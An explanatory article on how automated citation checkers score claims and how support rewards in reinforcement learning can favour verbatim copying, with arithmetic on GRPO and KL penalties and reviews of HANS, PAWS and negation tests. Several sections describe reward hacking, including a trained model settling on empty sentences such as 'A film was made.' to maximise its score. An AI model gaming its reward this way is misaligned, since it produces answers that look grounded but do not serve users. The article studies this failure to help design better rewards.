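# Word overlap in source checking, and why rewarding supported citations can teach models to copy

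## How a source check scores a cited claim and becomes a training reward

Many AI systems answer a question by retrieving documents and writing a reply that cites them. Search assistants write a paragraph or two, while "deep research" agents search and read for longer and write many pages. People can't check every citation by hand at that scale, so developers use another model, called a checker, to decide whether the cited source supports each claim. The share of claims that pass is the system's score for how well it keeps to its sources.

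Developers first used such scores to compare systems and now also train models on them. A support reward is a training score that rises with the share of an answer's claims or sentences that the checker marks as supported. Training pushes the model, called the policy, toward whatever raises that score.

Word overlap is the share of a claim's wording that also occurs in the source. It is a useful but unreliable clue to support. A sentence that reports a source faithfully usually reuses some of its words, but two sentences can share nearly every word and contradict each other, or share almost none and mean the same thing. A checker that treats shared wording as support, or different wording as a lack of it, is making an error called the overlap shortcut. A policy that copies its sources does well under such a checker because the wording matches, and it also does well under a checker without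 this flaw because the source supports the copied claim.

### Splitting an answer and pairing it with sources

The sentence is the easiest unit to check. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark for cited answers. ALCE splits each answer into sentences and pairs each sentence with the passages it cites, up to three 100-word extracts.

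A sentence can hold several claims that may need separate verdicts. In an example sentence from *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert reports, the writer cites a source for the claim that most perovskites (a family of crystals) are unstable, then adds without a citation that their own material is stable. The extraction step splits this into two claims, and only the general one about perovskites has a source to check. Each claim must also make sense alone. The pipeline in *CREDENCE* (2026) splits a sentence about Einstein's 1905 theory and his 1921 Nobel Prize at the word "and". The second claim then begins with "He", so the pipeline has to put the name back before anyone can check it.

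*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) describes a generated sentence reporting that some airlines call weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. The sentence contains four facts: two things that airlines argue and two that experts dispute. In the source interview, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. One of the four facts is therefore unsupported, so the whole sentence fails, even though the interview mentions weather, labour and control.

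Tang and colleagues found no consistent gain in accuracy from splitting sentences into such facts before checking them. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 0.3 points, their own best model's fell by 1.4, and the number of checks grew two- to fourfold. Many pipelines therefore still give one verdict per sentence.

Source checks also differ in how they handle a claim that rests on two documents. ALCE joins all the passages a sentence cites and checks the sentence against the joined text. Tang and colleagues check a sentence against each document in turn and accept it if any single document supports it, assuming that one document is enough to validate a claim. *ReportBench* (2025), which extracts cited statements from research reports, lists a statement once for every web address attached to it, so a conclusion drawn from two pages becomes two statement–page pairs. A checker that grades each pair alone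 can reject a sound conclusion even if it judges both pages correctly.

### Entailment models and judges

A checker is either an entailment model or a judge. An entailment model is a classifier trained on labelled pairs of texts to estimate the probability that one text follows from another. It takes the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, and developers usually count a probability above 0.5 as support. A judge is a general language model that receives the source, the claim and grading instructions.

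AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023) is a small entailment model built on RoBERTa, an older language model, and trained on 4.7 million text pairs from seven tasks, including paraphrase, question answering and summarisation. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes how it handles long texts. It splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (word pieces), scores each sentence of the answer against every chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence, and averages these scores.

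MiniCheck learned from far fewer examples, about 35,000, of which Tang and colleagues made 14,000. Their method trains the skill needed to check the airline sentence. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when combined, and a document containing both. It then wrote a second document that left out one of those sentences. The claim stays the same but the correct verdict changes, so the model cannot learn to answer from the claim alone.

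Tang and colleagues compared these checkers on 13,000 human-labeled test claims from ten datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Checker | Kind | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | entailment model | 355 million | 70.4 | $0.20 |
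| MiniCheck (largest version) | entailment model | 770 million | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | judge | not given | 75.3 | $107 |

These results are from 2024, and GPT-4 is no longer the strongest judge, but the cost column still shows why small checkers are attractive for training. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, ran 922 training steps with 32 answers each, or about 29,500 answers for one modest run. Their checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger relative of MiniCheck, had to grade every sentence in those answers. A score near 75 in the accuracy column means that about one verdict in four is wrong when supported and unsupported claims count equally. An average cannot show whether the errors are random or favour a particular kind of sentence. Errors that favour one kind of sentence are much worse in a reward, because training can teach the model to write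 more of those sentences.

Judges differ mostly in their instructions. The prompt in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tells the judge to return 1 if the cited page supports the facts, and 0 if the page contradicts them, omits them or leaves them unverifiable. The judge checks whether the specific facts, numbers and dates are present in the page, and whether they match or are consistent with it. A copied sentence easily passes this test, but a conclusion that the writer drew from the page passes only if the judge finds it consistent with the page.

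*CompareDR* (2026) uses a finer scale, with verdicts for partial support, contradiction and insufficient material. Its prompt lets the judge combine several pieces of evidence to support a claim, but not infer a missing premise. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) grades a whole report by the average support score of all its claim–source pairs and, separately, by the share of pairs with full support.

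### Citation recall and citation precision

ALCE's two measures are the standard way to score citations. Both use the same entailment model, TRUE, which returns 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise.

Citation recall gives each sentence in an answer a score of 1 if it cites at least one passage and the cited passages, joined together, entail it, and 0 otherwise. The answer's recall is the average of these scores.

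Citation precision is the average score of an answer's citations. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not entail the sentence by itself and the other cited passages entail the sentence without it. Suppose a sentence cites passages 2, 4 and 5, which together entail it. If passage 2 does not entail the sentence by itself, but 4 and 5 together do, the citation to passage 2 scores 0. If the sentence needs both 4 and 5, the citations to them score 1 each. If the three passages together did not entail the sentence, all three citations would score 0.

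A known gap in the rule is that it counts a passage as irrelevant if it supports only part of a sentence that the other passages already cover, though a reader might find it useful. Gao and colleagues had human annotators grade a sample of answers, and the automatic verdicts agreed with the annotators in 85.1% of cases for recall and 77.6% for precision. They attribute much of the lower agreement on precision to TRUE's inability to recognise partial support.

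### From a score to a reward

A system can optimise for the score without any training. Gao and colleagues sampled four answers per question from ChatGPT and kept the one with the highest citation recall. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, this raised automatic recall from 75.3 to 83.9 in the sample that people also graded, while human-graded recall rose from 74.7 to 79.3. So a little over half of the gain was real by human standards. On ELI5, a set of how-and-why questions from Reddit, most of the gain was real. The sample was small, but a gap between automatic and human gains is expected, since choosing the best-scoring answer also selects for the checker's mistakes.

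Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure over thousands of steps. The policy writes answers, the reward scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for mathematical problems. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the update for every token in that answer. A further term, the KL penalty, discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model. Suppose four answers earn support rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. Their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, and every sentence of the best answer is reinforced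 equally, whether or not it helped earn the reward. Rewards of 0.94, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.90 produce the same four advantages, because GRPO divides by the spread. A small but consistent bias in the checker's scores can therefore affect training as strongly as a large one.

Training on this score can lead to reward hacking, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions meet this condition only if one of them is constant. Restricting the reward to a narrower goal usually does not help. The share of supported sentences is a narrow proxy for a good answer, so the theorem implies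 that some policy could exploit it, but only experiments can show whether ordinary training finds that policy.

### Five claims and two sources

An invented example shows cases where a claim's wording is a poor guide to whether its source supports it. Source A reads, "The ferry company Norlin bought its rival Estra in 2011. The purchase was profitable within two years." Source B reads, "Both of Norlin's earlier takeovers lost money for a decade." The first four claims below cite source A, and the last cites both. The overlap column gives the share of the claim's words that occur anywhere in the cited text, and the last column gives the verdict of a crude checker that accepts every claim with an overlap above one half.

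| Claim | How it relates to the source | Overlap | Right verdict | Overlap verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry company Norlin bought its rival Estra in 2011. | verbatim copy | 100% | supported | supported |
| Norlin took over a competitor, Estra. | faithful paraphrase | 33% | supported | unsupported |
| The purchase was not profitable within two years. | near-copy with a negation | 88% | unsupported | supported |
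| The ferry company Estra bought its rival Norlin in 2011. | near-copy with roles swapped | 100% | unsupported | supported |
| The Estra deal made money far sooner than Norlin's previous ones. | synthesis of both sources | 36% | supported | unsupported |

The crude checker gets only the copied sentence right. Real checkers do much better, and tests on claims like these measure how much they still rely on word overlap. The swapped claim is the hardest for any method that counts words, because it uses the same words as the original in a different order. A checker can reject the synthesis for a reason unrelated to wording. Source A does not mention the earlier takeovers and source B does not mention Estra, so a checker that looks for one document supporting the whole claim will reject it even if it interprets both documents correctly.

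### A wrong verdict and a correct one that still favours copying

AlignScore can misjudge claims that differ only slightly in wording. Wang and colleagues gave it a source that puts the elevations of the Blue Ridge Mountains at about 2,000 ft. A claim with the figure "2,000 ft" scored 0.98, but the same claim with "2000 ft" scored 0.02. AlignScore also barely penalised a misspelt name. A claim about Napoleon's bride Marie Louise scored 0.99 with her name spelt correctly and 0.97 with "Mari Louze". Wang and colleagues fixed both errors by cleaning the training data and adding examples with altered names and numbers.

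Suppose a checker judges all five claims about the ferry companies correctly. The copy, the paraphrase and the synthesis all pass and earn the same support reward. But a policy that copies will almost never fail, while one that words its own sentences will sometimes write something like the negated or swapped claim and lose the reward. Copying is therefore the safest way to earn the reward, even though the checker made no mistakes.

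Gao and colleagues tested an extreme case of copying on ASQA by submitting the top retrieved passage as the answer and citing that same passage. This scored 99.4 on both citation recall and precision, while ChatGPT scored 73.6 on recall. The checker was right, because a passage does support itself. The copying is detectable in ALCE only because ALCE also measures fluency, which fell from ChatGPT's 66.6 to 20.8, and the share of correct short answers, which fell from 40.4 to 35.1. Submitting only the passage's first two sentences kept fluency normal and citation scores at 98.7, but the share of correct answers dropped to 18.9. A reward based only on the citation score would have been higher for both kinds of copying than for ChatGPT's answers.

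Improving the checker removes its errors but not this incentive to copy. If a policy copies more after training, the increase alone doesn't show whether the errors or the incentive caused it. Finding the cause requires testing the checker on claims whose correct verdict is known, and separately working out what the policy would be rewarded for if every verdict were right.

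## Why a support reward pays for copying even when the checker is right

If copied sentences pass a correct checker more often than sentences the model writes itself, the model can raise its support reward by copying more, even if its own writing gets no better.

To measure this, Pham and colleagues sort sentences by how much of their text appears word for word in the retrieved passages. A word counts as copied if it is part of a run of at least five consecutive words that also appears in the passages. A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words are copied, and as authored otherwise. A close paraphrase that changes every fourth word therefore counts as authored.

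### The reward as a straight line

Take an answer of n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a authored. Let s_c be the share of the copied sentences that the checker accepts, s_a the same share for the authored ones, and ρ = n_c/n the fraction of sentences that are copied. The checker accepts n_c·s_c copied sentences and n_a·s_a authored ones, so the support reward R is

R = (n_c·s_c + n_a·s_a)/n = ρ·s_c + (1 − ρ)·s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

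If the acceptance rates for copied sentences (s_c) and authored sentences (s_a) are fixed, the average reward is linear in ρ, the share of sentences that are copied, with slope s_c − s_a. In a response of n sentences, replacing one authored sentence with a copied one therefore raises the reward by (s_c − s_a)/n on average whenever copied sentences pass more often than authored ones.

Pham and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, on ASQA questions before any training on the reward. The checker marked 15.3% of the model's authored sentences and 4.2% of its copied ones as unsupported. So s_a is 0.847 for authored sentences, s_c is 0.958 for copied ones, and the slope is 0.111. The reward is about 0.869 when one sentence in five is copied and about 0.936 when four in five are.

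Copying more sentences requires no new skill. To earn the same increase while still copying one sentence in five, the model would have to more than halve the unsupported share of the sentences it writes itself, from 15.3% to about 7%.

The more a model copies, the less reward it gains from writing better, because any rise in s_a is multiplied by (1 − ρ). Making authored sentences five points more reliable adds 0.04 to the reward when one sentence in five is copied, but only 0.01 when four in five are. Copying also adds less reward as s_a approaches s_c. A policy that learns either to copy or to write reliably early in training therefore has little reward left to gain from learning the other.

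The slope is an average, and the gain depends on which sentence the model replaces. In a five-sentence answer from Qwen3.5-9B, replacing a random authored sentence with a copy adds about 0.02 to the reward, while replacing one that the checker would have rejected adds about 0.19. If an answer has five authored sentences and one is unsupported, it scores 0.8. Replacing the unsupported sentence with a supported copy raises the score to 1.0. The share of authored sentences that are supported also rises from 80% to 100%, although the model has improved none of them. A falling error rate among authored sentences can therefore be a side effect of copying.

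### How much of the slope comes from the checker's errors

The rates s_a and s_c are shares of accepted sentences, and a checker makes mistakes. Three numbers for each kind of sentence separate the facts from the mistakes. Let t be the share of sentences that the sources truly support, m the share of those supported sentences that the checker wrongly rejects, and f the share of unsupported sentences that it wrongly accepts. Then

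s = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

The first term counts sentences the checker accepts correctly, and the second counts those it accepts by mistake. The figures in this table are invented and describe a checker that is stricter with reworded text than with copied text.

| | Authored | Copied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly supported (t) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Missed support (m) | 0.10 | 0.02 | |
| False credit (f) | 0.20 | 0.50 | |
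| Accepted by the checker (s) | 0.816 | 0.970 | 0.154 |

About 0.054 of the observed 0.154 gap comes from the checker's errors, and the other 0.10 is real. A perfect checker would cut the extra reward for copying by about a third and leave the rest.

Missed support causes nearly all the damage in this example. It lowers the acceptance rate by 0.088 for authored sentences but by only 0.020 for copied ones. False credit slightly narrows the gap in acceptance rates because few copies are unsupported, even though the checker wrongly accepts half of those and only a fifth of the unsupported authored sentences. A checker that rejects faithful paraphrases can therefore do more harm when used as a reward than one that misses an altered word in a copied sentence.

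Errors that are equally common on both kinds of sentence have the opposite effect. If m were 0.10 and f were 0.20 for copied and authored sentences alike, the observed gap would be (1 − m − f) times the real gap of 0.10, or 0.07. These errors blur the difference between good and bad sentences, so copying gains a smaller advantage than it would under a perfect checker, and making the checker more accurate would increase that advantage.

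Pham and colleagues measured a gap of 0.111 on ASQA, which could come from a perfect checker and a real gap of that size, or from a biased checker and a smaller real gap. Finding t requires people to read the sources, and finding m and f requires test claims whose correct verdict is known. On another dataset, human labels show fewer errors in copied sentences than in authored ones, so at least there the checker doesn't cause the whole gap.

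### The citation rewards of two research agents

Rewards for research agents combine support with other goals. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter agent to search and write long cited reports. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained DeepRubric, an agent of the same size, and adapted its citation reward from DR Tulu's.

Both rewards start by splitting the report into claims. In DeepRubric, the text inside each citation tag is one claim, paired with the sources the tag names, and the text outside the tags forms uncited claims. A judge then gives every claim two scores. Recall measures how well the cited snippets, joined together, support the claim, with 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Precision measures relevance and is 1 if the snippets contain some key information from the claim and 0 if they don't.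 For an uncited claim, precision is 1, and recall depends on whether the judge rates the claim as needing a citation.

The harmonic mean F1 = 2rp/(r + p) combines recall r and precision p into one score per claim.

| Claim | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, fully supported, relevant source | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited, partially supported, relevant source | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cited, not supported | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
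| Uncited, needs a citation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncited, needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The citation reward is 0.6 times the average F1 plus 0.4 times a format score. In DR Tulu, the format score is the share of cited identifiers that belong to snippets the agent retrieved. DeepRubric also checks that the cited text isn't trivially short, that citations are spread across the report, and that the report cites up to six different sources. Apart from the length check, the format score doesn't depend on how the claims are worded.

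Suppose a report cites a relevant source for every claim and the judge finds every claim partially supported. If every claim were fully supported instead, the average F1 would rise by 1/3, which would add 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 to the citation reward. A policy can get this increase by reporting its sources more accurately or by staying closer to their wording.

In DeepRubric, the citation reward has a weight of 0.2, so this gain adds 0.04 to the total reward. Format has a weight of 0.2, search activity 0.1, and a rubric the remaining 0.5. The rubric is a list of criteria written for each question, seven on average, and a judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4. If seven criteria had equal weights, 0.04 would equal about one extra point on each of two criteria. About 42% of the criteria concern reasoning, such as a comparison or a conclusion, and a report made of copied sentences would probably lose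 points on them. Copying raises the total only if it adds more through citations than it loses on the rubric.

Shao and colleagues used their citation reward for only part of the training. They turned it off after 650 steps because it had converged and the judge calls slowed the run. Citation quality later dropped, so they turned it on again from step 3,350 until the run ended at step 4,000. They also anticipated that a model might copy retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision, and they give this as an example of behaviour that new rubric criteria can penalise during training.

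### A judge prompt that asks for near-identical wording

In the arithmetic above, full support depends only on content. In the prompt that Zhu and colleagues print for their citation judge, it also depends on wording. The prompt defines full support as most of the statement's information coming from the snippet or being supported by it, and adds that the statement and parts of the snippet "are almost identical". Partial support means that the snippet backs more than half of the content but omits or contradicts a small portion.

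A faithful paraphrase fits neither description. In an invented example, the source reads "The ferry company Norlin bought its rival Estra in 2011", and one claim is "Norlin took over a competitor, Estra." Nothing in the claim is missing from the source or contradicted by it, but the two sentences are far from identical. A judge that relies on the first part of the definition rates this as full support, for an F1 of 1, while a judge that requires near-identity rates it as partial support at best, for an F1 of 0.67. If the second judge graded a whole report this way, replacing every paraphrase with a copy would add the full 0.2 to the citation reward.

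Such a judge would be following its instructions exactly, so the prompt can introduce a preference for shared wording into the reward even if the judge has no such bias of its own. Only a test on reworded claims would show which part of the definition DeepRubric's judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, gives more weight.

The phrase appears in more than one project. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) uses a nearly identical prompt to evaluate citations, but with a stricter condition: full support applies only when the statement almost matches part of the snippet. The two prompts are so similar that they probably share a source. DR Tulu is not an established source for the phrase, because Shao and colleagues give the formulas in their paper but refer readers to their code for the citation prompts.

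Other judges have no wording condition. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), which covers a shared task on answering questions from retrieved documents, GPT-4o grades a statement as fully supported if the citation supports all the information in it. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* uses a broader prompt that also gives full support to a conclusion reasonably inferred from several pieces of information on a page. The Norlin paraphrase passes under both definitions. Removing the wording condition would therefore help paraphrase and, with the second definition, some synthesis, but authored sentences would still score lower than copied ones as long as they contain more real mistakes.

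### Why scoring whole answers reinforces copied sentences

GRPO, which both agents use, gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so training reinforces or discourages a copied sentence along with the rest of its answer. Pham and colleagues give an example with a group of two answers. The first has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and gets a reward of 1. The second has two supported sentences that the model wrote itself and one unsupported sentence, and gets a reward of 2/3. The mean is 5/6 and the standard deviation is 1/6, so the first answer has an advantage of +1 and the second −1. Training makes the copied sentence more likely and the two supported sentences in the second answer less likely.

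Deleting the unsupported sentence would remove the second answer's penalty. Its reward would then also be 1, and both advantages would be 0. The reward does not require the model to replace the deleted sentence with a correct one.

To see how often such misplaced credit occurs, Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from four models before training and worked out how GRPO would treat each sentence. They counted an authored sentence as grounded if the passages support it and the question alone does not. An empty sentence says so little that the question alone supports it. The table leaves out sentences whose answer scored exactly its group's mean, since GRPO neither rewards nor penalizes them. Half of the copied sentences are left out for this reason.

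| Kind of sentence | Share pushed up, among those moved |
|---|---|
| Grounded | 75.5% |
| Copied | 72.0% |
| Empty | 58.8% |
| Authored and unsupported | 20.7% |

GRPO's advantage is good at discouraging unsupported sentences, but it barely distinguishes copied sentences from grounded ones, and if anything slightly favours the grounded ones. So whole-answer scoring does not by itself favour copying. Training favours copying because answers with more copied sentences tend to get higher rewards, and it then reinforces everything in those answers.

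Scoring each sentence separately would remove the misplaced credit but not the incentive to copy. For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, copied sentences would earn credit 95.8% of the time and authored ones 84.7%. Sentence-level scoring does track the quality of individual sentences better, though still weakly. Pham and colleagues used the same sentence credits to compute an advantage for whole answers and one for single sentences, then compared both with a second checker's verdicts on about 22,000 non-empty authored sentences. The correlation was 0.07 for the whole-answer advantage and 0.21 for the sentence advantage.

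### Why a KL penalty leaves the incentive in place

Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as a policy drifts from its starting model, to stop the policy from exploiting its reward. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. For a reward R, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(R/β). For any β above zero, a higher-scoring answer therefore still gets a larger multiplier than a lower-scoring one.

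Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two answers, one with a reward of 0.869 for copying one sentence in five and the other with a reward of 0.936 for copying four in five. Pham and colleagues set β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, to 0.04, GRPO's default. The ideal policy then writes the second answer about 5.3 times as often as the first. With a penalty ten times as strong, it does so about 1.2 times as often. But a well-written answer that earned the same extra 0.067 would see the same drop. The penalty depends on how far the policy has moved, not on how it earned the reward, so a stronger penalty reduces both copying and honest improvement.

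This formula gives the result of ideal optimisation, and real training runs stop well short of it. GRPO also divides reward differences by the spread of scores in each group, so when the answers have similar scores, those differences become larger relative to the penalty than the calculation suggests.

Copying more may also increase a KL penalty only slightly. Qwen3.5-9B already takes nearly 39% of its words on ASQA from verbatim runs in the passages, so a policy that copies somewhat more mostly shifts toward answers its starting model would often write anyway. A KL penalty works better against behaviour the starting model almost never shows, such as replying with a single memorised sentence. In one run, a penalty still kept Qwen3.5-9B's copying near the starting level, though the policy declined more questions and wrote shorter answers.

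The two research agents had less protection than this. Shao and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.001 to stabilise training, and Zhu and colleagues used no penalty. At 0.001, if two answers start out equally likely, a reward difference of 0.01 would make one about 22,000 times as likely as the other under the ideal policy, so the penalty does almost nothing to limit a gain from copying.

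### What arithmetic cannot show

The slope gives the value of copying if a policy tries it. Whether the policy finds this shortcut depends on the answers it samples, because GRPO can only reinforce text the model has produced. If all the answers to a question copy equally, their scores carry no information about the benefit of copying. If some copy more than others, the signal is a small average advantage in noisy scores. Whether the policy follows that signal depends on the learning rate, the length of training and the other parts of the reward.

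The formula also treats the acceptance rates as fixed, but training changes them. If a policy's own sentences come to be accepted as often as its copies, it gains nothing more from copying. The formula doesn't predict how fast a model can learn to write that well.

Copying is not the only way to earn a high support reward. The reward is a share, so one safe sentence can earn as much as a careful ten-sentence answer. A fully copied answer, a fully correct answer in the model's own words and a string of empty sentences can all reach the maximum of 1. When Pham and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the support reward without a KL penalty, the model nearly stopped copying and settled on sentences such as "A film was made."

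## Entailment models tested on claims that share words but not meaning

By 2018, before support rewards became common, researchers were building test sets that can expose an entailment model's missed support and false credit. These sets use matched or nearly matched pairs of items that differ in one controlled respect. Some pairs use the same words with different meanings, such as "Norlin bought Estra" and "Estra bought Norlin". If a checker accepts both, word order isn't affecting its verdict. A tester can also reword a claim without changing its meaning. If the verdict changes, the wording caused it, because nothing else differs. Ordinary test sets can't isolate these effects, since in ordinary text a claim that shares most of its words with the source is usually supported.

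### HANS and its three heuristics

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that entailment models had learned three rules of thumb, each a special case of the one before. They built a test set called HANS in which each rule gives the wrong answer half the time. The last two columns show how often BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, gave the right answer.

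| Heuristic | The premise supposedly entails | Premise and hypothesis where this fails | BERT when entailed | BERT when not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence built from its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. | 99% | 4% |
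| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause inside it | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. | 98% | 16% |

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates per heuristic, five in which the premise entails the hypothesis and five in which it doesn't, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose a vocabulary in which almost any noun can be the subject or object of almost any verb, so that a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it describes something unlikely.

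The models were all trained on MNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs in which crowd workers wrote a hypothesis that follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. BERT got 84% of MNLI's test pairs right. Three older networks scored between 67% and 77% on the same pairs, and on HANS none of them rejected more than 11% of the false hypotheses in any group.

People also found HANS hard, but they weren't biased towards answering "yes". Crowd workers averaged 76%, with nearly the same accuracy on entailed and non-entailed items, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd average excludes just over half of the participants because they failed simple control questions.

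Some templates resemble mistakes that a cited report could easily contain. When the premise began with "probably" and the hypothesis dropped the word, BERT rejected the hypothesis only 8% of the time. When the premise was that the tourists said something and the hypothesis stated it as fact, BERT rejected it 22% of the time. In the subsequence cases, "The lawyer danced" is copied word for word from its source but is still false. A writer who copies a fragment can lose the condition or attribution that made it true, and a checker with this shortcut will miss the error.

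HANS doesn't measure how often such claims turn up in real text. In MNLI's training data, only 2,419 pairs, or 0.6%, have a hypothesis built entirely from words in the premise, and the premise fails to entail the hypothesis in only 261 of them. A model can therefore fail almost completely on HANS with little effect on its accuracy on ordinary data, which is how one could score 84% and still have this flaw. The flaw can also have little effect on a reward. In the invented figures used earlier for a biased checker, 98% of copied sentences were truly supported. If that checker accepted every unsupported copy instead of half of them, the acceptance rate for copies would rise by one point.

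### Scrambled paraphrases

The same weakness appeared in paraphrase detection, which amounts to checking entailment in both directions. For *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built 108,463 pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, some paraphrases and some not. In one pair, the first question is whether a bad person can become good, and the second is whether a good person can become bad.

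To make sentence pairs that share words but not meaning, a program labels each word in a real sentence by type, swaps words or names of the same type, and keeps the result if a language model scores it as about as natural as the original. Swapping usually changes the meaning, so to get enough true paraphrases, Zhang and colleagues also translated sentences into German and back, which usually keeps the meaning while moving some words around. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed.

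After training on 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora, BERT correctly classified 90.5% of ordinary Quora pairs and 33.5% of scrambled ones. About 31% of the scrambled pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would have done about as well.

Both kinds of PAWS pair and all the HANS items have high word overlap, so a checker could pass both tests and still reject a faithful claim that shares few words with its source. The earlier arithmetic suggests that rejecting supported claims can do more harm in a reward than crediting unsupported ones. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) collects paraphrases that share as few words as possible, but it uses them to test paraphrase detectors, not source checkers.

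### Negation

In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) took 500 pairs from each of the entailment datasets MNLI, SNLI and RTE, and added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. People then labelled the 4,500 new pairs.

In one example, the premise is that the lot on which a building stands had been vacant, and the hypothesis is that the lot had been vacant. Adding "not" to just one of the sentences makes them contradict each other, and adding it to both restores the entailment. Negation doesn't always change the labels this way. For example, the premise that two people are not working on computers neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis that they are near computers.

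RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, dropped from 87.9% accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs to 66.7% on negated ones. On SNLI it dropped from 91.6% to 51.9%, below the 56.5% a model would get by always choosing the most common label.

These drops probably overstate how much accuracy a source check would lose. On the MNLI and SNLI pairs, Hossain and colleagues count confusing "contradicts" with "neither" as an error, but a source check treats both as unsupported. Negation errors also don't all come from word overlap. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier evidence that words like "not" and "never" strongly predict contradiction in these datasets, so a model can learn to reject any hypothesis containing them. That tendency counteracts the overlap shortcut, but it would also make a checker reject a negative finding that a report has stated correctly.

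### Why training data rewards the shortcut

An entailment model learns whatever predicts the label, and word overlap predicts it well. Of the 2,419 MNLI pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 are entailed, so a model that always accepts such pairs is right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a model can handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation. That leaves 128 clear counterexamples to the overlap shortcut, or about one in 3,000 training pairs.

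The Quora data has the same gap. Only about 1,000 of its 400,000 pairs use exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. Hossain and colleagues found that only 1.2% of SNLI's sentences contain negation, compared with 22.6% in MNLI. But in about half of the MNLI pairs they examined, a reader could ignore the negation and still reach the right label.

Model design plays some part, since the network that reads sentences as grammatical trees did better than the other two older models on parts of HANS. But McCoy and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the training data. Other work had shown that BERT tracks subjects and verbs well, yet it got 0% on HANS items that swap subject and object. BERT probably had the information it needed, but training on MNLI almost never required it to use that information.

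### Small edits to evidence and summaries

HANS sentences are short and artificial, while a source check compares a claim with a real document. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) comes closer to that task. Its test set, VitaminC, keeps the claim fixed and changes the source, using more than 100,000 Wikipedia revisions that altered a fact, along with some synthetic ones. Suppose an editor updates a town's population from 89,000 to 99,000. The old sentence contradicts the claim that more than 90,000 people live there and the new one supports it, although they differ in a single figure. The claim writers were told not to copy the source's wording, which further weakens overlap as a clue.

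When the evidence changed in a way that should flip the verdict, a model changed its verdict in 56% of cases without VitaminC training and in 86% with it. Whenever its verdict stayed the same, the model must have been wrong about at least one of the two versions of the evidence.

*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) introduces SummEdits, a benchmark covering ten domains in which a checker must decide whether a small edit to a summary makes it inconsistent with its document. General language models had matched specialised checkers on older benchmarks, but most did poorly on SummEdits, and the best, GPT-4, was still 8% below estimated human performance. *SummExecEdit* (2024) used language models to generate harder edits, and its best detector, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73% accuracy. Both results come from large general models, so they don't show how well a small entailment model would do on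 the same edits.

### How far counterexamples and larger models repair it

Training on counterexamples fixes the cases they cover. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style examples to MNLI, about 8% of its size, and BERT then scored 100% on every group in HANS. Its MNLI accuracy only rose from 84.1% to 84.4%, so that score reflected neither the problem nor the fix. Adding about 12,000 scrambled pairs raised BERT's PAWS score from 33.5% to 85.0% without changing its score on ordinary Quora pairs. A network that ignores word order gained one point from the same examples.

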